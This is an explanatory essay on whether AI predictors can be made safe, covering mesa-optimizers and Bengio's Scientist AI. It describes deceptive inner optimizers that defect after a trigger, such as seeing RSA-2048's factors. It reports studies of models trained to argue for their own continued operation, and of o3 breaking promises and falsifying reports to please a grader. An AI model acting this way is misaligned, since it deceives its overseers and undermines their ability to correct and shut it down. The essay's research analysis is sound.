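*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes between a training process that optimizes and a trained model that does. Training an image classifier involves a search for parameters that produce few errors, but the classifier doesn't search for anything. Other networks might run a search of their own. For example, a network that has to predict the next move in games between strong chess players will probably do better if it looks for good moves. A search process that arises inside a trained model without anyone designing it is an inner optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer". The paper warns that the safety properties of a training procedure may not transfer to an inner optimizer it produces.

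The chess search is harmless, because its goal concerns only the board. A dangerous inner optimizer would need several more things to be true:

1. Its goal concerns the world outside the computation.
2. The network represents the fact that training will change its parameters if it predicts badly.
3. It works out that such a change could remove the goal, and therefore predicts accurately.
4. Once it judges that training has ended, or that a particular error would bring a large enough gain, it gives a false answer.

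Training adjusts a network only in response to its errors, and this network need not make more errors than an honest one until the last step of training. Testing has a similar limit. Hubinger and colleagues point out that some features of the real world are much easier to check than to fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A network that gave false answers only after seeing those factors would pass every test, because the testers couldn't show it the factors.

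The best reply is that a deceptive network is needlessly complicated. Hubinger and colleagues think predictors are the easiest case of this problem they know of, because the objective of predicting is so simple, and they consider pre-training on text relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents. The prior in Hibbard's book gives a rough idea of why. An honest network and a deceptive one both need a model of the world. The honest one then just outputs its forecast, while the deceptive one also needs a goal, a planner and the reasoning that connects accurate predictions to the goal. If all this took only 20 extra bits, the prior would make the deceptive network about a million times less probable than the honest one.

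In a game, planning towards an outcome earns rewards, so training strengthens the planning. When a network learns from a finished record, its outputs don't affect events, so no training example rewards it for pursuing a goal in the world. Such a goal would have to arise as a by-product of something else that helps with prediction.

These considerations suggest that a deceptive predictor is unlikely, but they are far from a proof. Gradient descent doesn't measure program length, and the instruction "output the forecast" doesn't specify what to forecast. Hubinger and colleagues compare training data to the output of cameras pointed at the world. A network might learn to predict what a particular data-collection procedure picks up, or any stream of data that looks similar. These two kinds of predictor would give the same outputs on the whole training set but could differ afterwards.

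They also have to assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output to be the best prediction at that moment and never to make later predictions easier. A predictor without this property might want to turn the world into a supercomputer. Cohen and Hutter's argument about the "attention director" supports the assumption. Bengio and colleagues go further and try to bound the probability that training finds a dangerous predictor.

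### Agents among the hypotheses

Even a perfect learner might end up with agents in its model. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign". This prior, which AIXI uses, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. People still dispute Christiano's claim in posts such as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*

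Mark Xu's post *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lays out the argument. A very short program can specify a universe with simple laws. If that universe is hospitable and runs for long enough, agents with preferences will emerge in it. Influence helps with most goals, so these agents gradually gain control of more of their universe. For the program to count as a hypothesis about someone's data, it must also specify which part of the universe to read as output. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, the output could be the state of one cell sampled at regular intervals, or whether the number of cells that are on is odd or even.

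The agents might realize that someone in another universe is using programs like theirs to make predictions. They could then take control of the places such a program would most likely read. By reproducing that person's record faithfully, they would keep their program among the candidates while competing programs were ruled out. When an important decision depended on the next prediction, they could output a false one that served their own ends.

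Whether this would work depends on program lengths. Suppose the honest hypothesis takes 300 bits to specify our universe's laws and another 200 to locate the observer's camera. The rival also takes 300 bits for its laws, but only 120 to locate the output that its inhabitants use to imitate the camera. The rival is 80 bits shorter, so it gets 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times the weight. Both fit the record perfectly, so more data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. The camera takes more bits to locate because it sits in an arbitrary place, whereas the rival's inhabitants can choose a place that is easy to describe. These lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the rival were 80 bits longer, the honest hypothesis would get 2⁸⁰ times the weight instead.

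Christiano later retold the argument from the agents' point of view in the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* In his story, our own civilization lasts for a very long time, spreads through the universe and comes to believe that it exists in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior. He conceded that the story was not particularly realistic.

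One difficulty is that the agents can't see which part of their world anybody reads, so they may do no better than guess. But random guessing is still a strategy, and a civilization with billions of years to think might find a better one. Another difficulty is that the agents live inside a program, and no program can compute the universal prior exactly. According to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, the agents' plan works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes much less computing power than using it. A commenter replied that gaps like this are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ so much in efficiency. The commenter has a point, since Hutter has proved theorems about AIXI, which no computer can run.

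Hibbard's observer would also be vulnerable. Its programs have a fixed amount of memory, but with enough memory, one could simulate a small universe with inhabitants. Since the learning rule keeps only the highest-scoring program, such a program would determine the whole report if it outscored the others by a single bit. Hibbard's proposition would still be true even then, because the observer would have accurately reported the program that its rule selected.

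The argument is much weaker for a learner with limited computation. A language model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations for each word or word fragment it predicts. A laptop can do that in a fraction of a second, and it is far too little computation to simulate the history of a civilization. A penalty for running time or memory, like the one BoMAI applies to its models, also makes a learner less likely to favor models that simulate universes. The danger therefore grows as engineers approach the exact, unlimited search covered by Hibbard's proof, but it seems remote for present-day networks.

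### Goals borrowed from the record

A network far too small to simulate a civilization can still estimate what a particular person or AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about this ability. They assume that training has fully succeeded, so the model is a pure predictor with no aims of its own, and ask what could go wrong when people use it.

Their answer starts with chess. In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022 it was almost certainly a machine. A good predictor that sees very strong work will likewise infer that an AI produced it, and will continue as that AI would. They found a hint of this in GPT-3.5, which wrote a bland article on the future of AI and ended it with the statement that an AI writer was the author. (OpenAI had fine-tuned this model after pre-training, which may have made it more inclined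 to describe the author as an AI.)

Suppose someone asks such a predictor to continue a document, dated next year, that contains a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI. Suppose also that the chance that people find and publish a solution by then is one in a million, the chance that a hostile superintelligence exists by then is one in 10,000, and the chance that it would publish a fake solution is one in ten. A fake is then ten times as probable as a real solution, so the predictor should assign about 91% probability to a superintelligence having written the document. For an ordinary alignment paper, the same calculation would give a probability of almost zero, because people write such papers all the time but are very unlikely to produce a complete solution.

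This can do harm even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries their hardest to write what a malign superintelligence would write. That researcher's advice would be untrustworthy, and hundreds of such researchers could be a serious danger. Predicting the future is safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist in it, but then people have less need of the predictor's help.

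The people a model simulates can also cause problems. If a company made its decisions by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates, the simulated Gates might work out from the questions that he was running a company, conclude that he was in a simulation, and react unpredictably. And if a model concludes that it is predicting its own output, accuracy no longer constrains what it writes, because any prediction it makes will be correct.

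Hubinger and colleagues propose asking the predictor only for text that humans would write in situations without advanced AI. They also suggest labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a user can specify a source precisely. Their case is reasonable, but asking only for human writing limits the predictor to work that people might plausibly have done.

A better defence is for the observer to report on the agents it models without speaking for them. "This AI would probably recommend plan A" is a forecast about an AI, and it can be true and useful even if the AI is hostile. The modelled AI's goal affects the world only when somebody treats the recommendation as advice. Hibbard's observer outputs a model rather than a continuation of a text, but his acting agent then has to run that model, including any AIs in it.

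### What models trained only on text do

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first controlled study of how text about AI affects the alignment of models trained on it. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in how much of their training text discussed AI and how that text portrayed it. For one model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9% of the documents. For two others, they made about 1% of the training text out of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, that showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

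They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. The bad action always offered an advantage that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to evaluators to follow the official specification. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and 1,503 came from textbooks. The invented documents covered only the first group, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

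| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary text scored close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it shows no drive towards self-preservation. Adding a great many stories about misbehaving AIs raised the score by only six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others. Stories about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over to situations that the stories didn't cover.

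Tice and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant, and they describe their test as measuring how the model predicts such an assistant will behave. The results are therefore good evidence about goals that a model picks up from characters in its training text, but not evidence for or against a hidden inner optimizer, which would choose whichever answer served its goals. The models were also small by current standards and only chose between written options.

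The effect outlasted further training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised training on conversations, then training on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action in 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the one initially trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit, and general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

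This remedy is easy to use on a chatbot but awkward for an observer, whose one job is to report accurately. Millions of invented stories about well-behaved AIs would give it false evidence about how AIs behave. It might then underestimate the risks of the acting agent that people meant to build from its report. Marking the stories as invented would probably protect the observer's accuracy but lose much of their good influence. When Højmark and colleagues used invented documents for another purpose, they left out a standard marker at the start of each one because a model trained with the marker partly suppresses the implanted facts when the marker is absent.

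Imitation can also teach a model to argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on rewritten answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one, the model replies to "Are you alive?" by denying that it is alive in the biological sense and then explaining why continuing to operate matters. The researchers tested the trained model in 36 scenarios, in which another model talked with it for up to eight turns and a judge scored its self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one scenario, it worked at a university help desk during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, not a sales pitch, but the model recommended keeping itself available throughout the migration. The judge scored this 8 because the model clearly advocated for its continued operation, without refusal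 or deception.

The model had learned to produce the kind of text it was shown and had received no reward for staying switched on. Hibbard's record would contain vast numbers of conversations with surrogates. If the surrogates often pleaded to continue operating, an observer that learned by predicting text would learn to predict the pleas and might produce them whenever someone addressed it as an AI.

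### What training on rewards adds

Almost all AI systems in use have gone through reinforcement learning after their initial training on text. An automatic grader scores the model's behavior, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes two things that can go wrong. A reward-hacking model gets high scores by unintended means, like the boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting points, though it had no concept of reward. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts on that reasoning. It may behave perfectly, for instance by not cheating on a test because a grader would probably notice.

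Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader acts just like one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two aims by changing what models believed about the grader. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that developed its abilities without safety training. They trained one copy of each version to predict invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy to predict documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

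| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

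Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one authority. It usually identified the right authority, but often failed for a model trained to please users. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training that rewarded cheating. On one question of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

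In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reward training, and did not find the effect. The training run may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's training.

One theory is that training in varied environments favors reward-seeking over ordinary rules of thumb. Suppose reward-seeking starts out a million times rarer than each rule of thumb, and each round of training multiplies the frequency of whatever earned a reward by 1.1. After 200 rounds in a single environment, reward-seeking is still a million times rarer than a rule that works there, because both have grown by the same factor. If the 200 rounds are instead split evenly among ten environments that each need a different rule, each rule grows for only 20 rounds, while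 reward-seeking works everywhere and grows for all 200. Reward-seeking then gains a factor of 1.1¹⁸⁰, about 28 million, on each rule and ends up about 28 times as common.

*Physics of RL* makes this argument with a toy model. Given enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate in the model, no matter how rare it was at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team verified the framework in experiments with different training pipelines and models.

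Training on text is even more varied, but the strategy that works across all documents is to model the world that produced them. Modelling the grader doesn't help, because the right answer is whatever the record contains. The closest counterpart to reward-seeking is a predictor that matches the record even where the record is misleading. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example in which a camera monitors a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, a predictor of camera images will forecast a picture of a safe diamond, misinforming people without having any goal.

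The o3 experiment supports this distinction only indirectly, because it compares less reward training with more. Even the early version of o3 had gone through some reward training, so its 16-point gap doesn't measure a passive learner. A direct test would apply the same method to a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and to a copy trained on more text with an equal amount of computation.

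However, the experiment did include some passive training. The models only learned to predict the invented documents, which described what the authorities wanted and not how any AI behaved, but this still changed the models' behaviour. In the late version, a change of belief moved the rate of broken promises from 9% to 87%, while the same change had much less effect in the early version. Text apparently supplied the belief in both cases, and reward training made the model act on it. A pure observer might learn exactly what its graders want without any tendency to act on it.

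The two kinds of training also interact. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes work at Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat for rewards also began to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary alignment training fixed this in chat but not in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour removed the problem. The characters in a model's training documents thus seem to influence how rewards change it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, studies how much the starting point matters. In the calculation with ten environments, if reward-seeking had started out a billion times rarer than the rules of thumb, it would still have been about 35 times rarer than any one of them after the same 200 rounds.

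The available evidence suggests that a model trained only to predict is safer to question than the same model after long training on rewards. It is also harder to question, because it continues documents rather than answering questions. Developers usually solve this with more training, often on rewards, but the builders of an observer would need another way to get answers from it.

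## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in outcomes?

Scientist AI is a proposed system that people could question without first training it to please them. A user would enter a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and the system would return the probability that the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025, combining a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted it to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

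The 2025 paper presented its argument without equations. In 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* added a mathematical framework and a theorem about the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. "Disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in what its answers bring about. The design involves preparing the data, training a predictor on it, and then deciding which of the predictor's answers to release.

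### Turning claims into records

An ordinary language model learns from text as it stands, so if the internet filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, a model trained on them would tend to say so too. In Scientist AI's data, each page becomes a record that a particular source made the claim at a particular time. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, points out that even when a statement is false, it is true that somebody made it. Bengio and colleagues call this conversion of the data contextualization, and Bengio calls it a "truthification pipeline" in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

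The process records direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts. It records everything else as a "communication act", with the speaker, place and date. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can become the true statement that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!"

When a record contains a claim, the system must also consider whether the claim is true, because its truth might explain why someone made it. Suppose 30 websites say that a herbal tea cures colds, and the system starts with a 10% probability that it does. If the tea works, the chance of finding those 30 pages is 20%. If it doesn't, the chance is still 15%, because sellers would advertise it anyway. The probability that the tea works then rises only to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.15), or 13%. A model trained to continue text would instead have learned mainly to repeat the claim.

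The same treatment applies to goals. If surrogates in Hibbard's record had pleaded to stay switched on, the contextualized record would state that they had pleaded, and the predictor would have to explain why they did so but would not be trained to plead itself.

People question the predictor in the form reserved for facts, but outside science and mathematics nearly all of its data consists of claims. It might therefore learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say X". The two agree almost everywhere in the data and differ only where people are wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that treating a fact as a fact is the most compact way to account for the data, because a single fact can explain many records at once, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions. They present this as an assumption to test, for example with pairs of questions that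 differ only in whether they ask what is true or what someone would say. The reply seems stronger where the data includes measurements that could contradict the experts than where everyone shares the same mistake and nobody has measured anything.

There are no measurements for questions of value. The paper's accuracy guarantees cover only statements that are definitely true or false, so the system might predict that most people would call an act wrong without settling whether the act is wrong. Such predictions would have been enough for Hibbard, who wanted to model people's values rather than work out which values are correct.

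Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Sorting the internet this way would presumably require another AI system, whose errors and biases would enter the data.

### Training towards a posterior

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given everything in the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is a fixed set of n records, y is the statement in question and x is any context the user supplies. P₀ is a prior over causal models of the world that favours shorter models, as Hibbard's prior does. But the posterior averages over every model the data allows, as AIXI does, rather than keeping only the best one.

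Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so a neural network, Q, learns to approximate it by minimizing an objective, J, that is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every question. The network starts from random parameters because a model already trained to imitate text might retain goals it had learned to imitate.

A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might help answer a hard question. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a lemma. If Q gives the lemma an 80% chance of being true, and the conjecture a 95% chance if the lemma holds and 10% if it doesn't, the conjecture's overall probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 78%. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call this component the generator, argue that it can safely produce misleading arguments as long as a neutral Q evaluates them. If Q were perfect, every lemma would lead to the same weighted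 average. With an imperfect Q, the choice of lemma can change the answer, much as a lawyer can influence a jury by choosing which true facts to mention.

### What training may use

Training to match a posterior could still favour predictors that influence events, so Bengio and colleagues add a requirement called consequence-invariance. The objective, the rule for adjusting the network, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the network) must not favour or penalize a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. This applies to actual, predicted and desired consequences, including good ones, since a predictor trained to prevent harm would have a reason to shape events.

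| Use of information | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Scoring the predictor against the fixed data | Yes |
| Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the fixed data | Yes |
| Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy after deployment | No |
| Rewarding answers that users liked | No |
| Rewarding answers that led to good outcomes | No |
| Training the predictor to forecast what an answer would cause | Yes |
| Adding events after deployment to the data for a later training run | Yes, as ordinary records |

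The third row's caution is warranted even though accuracy is desirable, because choosing the more accurate predictor can mean choosing one whose forecasts cause the outcomes they predict. The regulator who kept the more accurate of two bank forecasters made this choice, and kept the one whose forecasts had caused bank runs.

Consequence-invariance applies to the signals within a training run. It doesn't prevent a slower selection across runs, because people will decide which designs to continue partly by how earlier versions turned out. A second predictor will also learn from a world that the first one influenced.

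### Forecasting effects without a reward for causing them

The predictor must be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, because the release stage depends on those forecasts. Its training therefore includes questions such as "How likely is a run on this bank if the system answers 95%?" The question fixes the answer in advance, written do(answer = 95%), so the predictor only estimates what would follow and does not choose the answer. The answer is treated as an intervention, like the model's own choice of box in the game with the prize and the frog, so it provides no evidence about the past.

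Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective with two parts:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first part fits the predictor's beliefs about the past, and about how the world works, to the data. The second makes its forecasts follow from those beliefs. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which prevents training from changing the beliefs to suit the forecasts. For example, training couldn't make the predictor regard depositors as more excitable just because that would make its forecasts easier to get right. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this objective fully satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

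It is also unclear how accurate such forecasts would be, and Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. The data can show what happened after published forecasts, but it contains much less information about forecasts that nobody published. The predictor therefore has the same kind of coverage gap as an observer of careful surrogates.

### A symmetry between futures

The formal definition treats consequence-invariance as a symmetry. Take any reshuffling σ of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

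Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such reshuffling, so that it treats the swapped futures alike. A training process is consequence-invariant if reshuffling the predictors before and after a training step leaves the probability of that step unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A half-trained network almost certainly lacks it, because its errors are lopsided, so they require the symmetry only of the training process and its objective.

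Their main example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the deployed predictor's forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the marker to position 10 without making an error, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

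Swapping left and right gives a test for consequence invariance. A consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts at positions 5 and −5 must add up to 100%. The predictor that steers towards position 10 gives 75% at both, so it fails. But one that steers towards position 0 gives 25% at 5 and 75% at −5, so it passes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They also note that how well the method protects against steering depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, but they don't analyse how many there are. Many outcomes that matter for safety, such as whether a machine stays switched on, have no obvious mirror image.

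The example also qualifies the claim in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that accuracy and safety support each other, so there is no trade-off between them. The claim may hold for a predictor that has to lie to do harm, but the predictor that steers the marker never lies, and it is just as accurate as one that always forecasts 50%.

### Releasing an answer

Scientist AI leaves the choice between accurate forecasts to ordinary software, called the Scaffold. When an answer could affect its own truth, the Scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

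q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q))

The forecast must still be accurate after people have read it, as both 20% and 95% were in the bank-run example of performative prediction. The Scaffold has to choose between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which here is 20%.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking one answer, and proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on the whole set or any part of it. A smallest such set always exists. One builds it by starting with the probabilities that would hold if the system refused to answer, then repeatedly adding those that would result from people's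 reactions to each part of the set.

If depositors stay calm without a forecast, the smallest set contains only 20%, because announcing 20% also leads to 20%. Heitzig's second version must include every self-fulfilling forecast, so it would contain at least 20% and 95%. Either version leaves the machine nothing to choose, but people still have to choose between the versions. A regulator who hears "20%, 95% or something else" learns mainly that the announcement affects the outcome.

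Before releasing a number, the Scaffold also runs a safety check, the guardrail. It asks the predictor how likely some harmful event H would be if it released the answer, and how likely H would be if it released nothing:

added risk = logit Q(H | do(release q)) − logit Q(H | do(release nothing))

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the user receives no prediction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55% but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the added risk would be about 3.7. The logarithmic scale makes the check strict about rare disasters, because a rise from one in a million to two in a million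 counts as much as a rise from 33% to 50%.

The threshold for single answers doesn't guarantee that a long series of them is safe, because small risks can add up. Suppose the Scaffold releases 1,000 answers that each add 0.01, and the effects accumulate. The total is 10, enough to raise the chance of a disaster from one in 100,000 to about 18%.

### The safety bound

Training involves chance, for example in the network's starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering at all. Their theorem states that at every step of training,

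probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms are defined by grouping the predictors that random initialization could produce into narrow bands of loss, so that those in the same band do about equally well on the training objective. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band. For example, with invented numbers, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

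To prove this, suppose that at some step training has a 30% chance of being in one band and a 70% chance of being in another. The dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average of the two, weighted by those chances, can't be larger than that.

The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it would hold even for a training method that always produced a dangerous predictor. If one in a billion predictors were dangerous at the start, C_bad for that method would be at least a billion, and the bound would be at least 100%, which rules out nothing. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that C_bad and the initial share of dangerous predictors are both small.

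The argument about R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. The harm happens only if a guardrail misjudges 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. They call the calculation illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

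The dangerous fraction depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 wrongly classifies emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless. That one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, in which case the dangerous fraction would be about one in 1,000. Surrogates that share a bias have the same weakness.

In an appendix to the paper, Bengio and colleagues replace independence with a geometric argument. They represent a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each possible question. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 1% of them concern the harm, and the arrow points in a random direction. On average, 1% of the squared error lies in the harmful dimensions. The chance that at least 2% does is at most about three in a billion, and with 100,000 dimensions it is at most 10⁻⁸⁵. But a real network's errors don't point in random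 directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument could fail if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary a great deal with little effect on its loss. A network that gives false answers only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048 seems to be such a case.

The argument about C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. Nothing in the training signal marks a predictor as dangerous, so training could favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share a feature that training rewards. For example, a dangerous predictor might contain an inner optimizer that happens to improve its predictions.

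### What has been proved and measured

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| R_shell is small | Argued, not measured |
| C_bad is small | Argued, not measured |
| The trained predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed, given enough computing power |
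| The exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, separately for each harm and use |

If the last two rows both hold, the system becomes safe once training brings it close enough to the posterior, however common dangerous predictors were during training. This doesn't depend on the two middle rows. The bound is for predictors that are not yet that close to the posterior, which will include any real network.

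The last row leaves out a significant limit. The paper measures danger by the risk the posterior assigns, rather than the actual risk. Suppose two common drugs are deadly in combination but no record mentions it. The posterior might put the risk at one in 10,000 when it is really one in ten. A predictor that approved the combination would cause deaths without counting as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not cover honest mistakes like this, deliberate misuse, or data that someone has selected to steer the posterior.

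Bengio and colleagues also say that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. They propose looking for evidence against a small R_shell by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none in a million would show only that the fraction was probably below about three in a million. R_shell also describes networks with random parameters, which almost never predict well. Researchers can't reach the low-loss bands just by drawing networks at random, so Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics.

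None of the research that LawZero listed on its website in November 2026 tests the predictor. The only experiment listed there tested existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often answered perfectly. Given examples, the models could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, dropout and random noise. Developers have used dropout during training, and they sometimes add random noise when a model is in use. A model might therefore be able to tell whether it is in training, which a deceptive inner optimizer would need to know.

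Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on Scientist AI itself is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components.

### Is the line between agents and predictors too sharp?

Some early readers of the 2025 proposal objected that it separated agents from other systems too neatly. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but if someone always plays the move it rates highest, the same program plays chess. A defender agreed that agency is a matter of degree, but argued that training still makes a large difference. At one extreme, training a system on a company's share price over many years, with constant feedback from the world, would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. At the other, the system's score depends only on its answers and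 not on what they cause, which makes an agent much less likely.

The later work mostly accepts that agency comes in degrees. Fornasiere and colleagues divide it into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which can vary, and aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The critics also doubted that a powerful system could be ignorant of its own situation, since it would probably form hypotheses about itself. The 2026 design doesn't rely on such ignorance, because the predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers.

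Another objection is that if agency helps a system find answers, a design that suppresses it will need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power might bring agency back. Bengio and colleagues argued the opposite in 2025, that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single correct solution. The critic's extreme example was to draw networks at random until one predicts well, which few people would consider safer than ordinary training. In the terms of the later theorem, this method has a C_bad of exactly 1 because it involves no training, so its safety depends entirely on R_shell. Anyone who would distrust a network found this way has a reason to doubt that R_shell is small.

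A system might also know things that its answers don't reveal, a problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words and that Q assigns each one a probability. A reason that sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion would make these probabilities inconsistent, which training penalizes. They concede that beliefs the system can't put into words could remain hidden, but argue that these would be dangerous only if they led to coordinated errors, which the bound is supposed to show are rare. This reply therefore depends on the case for a small R_shell.

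A predictor that never acts may be less competitive than systems that run experiments and use tools. Bengio and colleagues would put any necessary agency into the Scaffold, where people can inspect it, but their theorem doesn't cover agents built this way or several predictors that interact. *AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) therefore treats the predictor as one of several safeguards, along with independent checks and monitoring.

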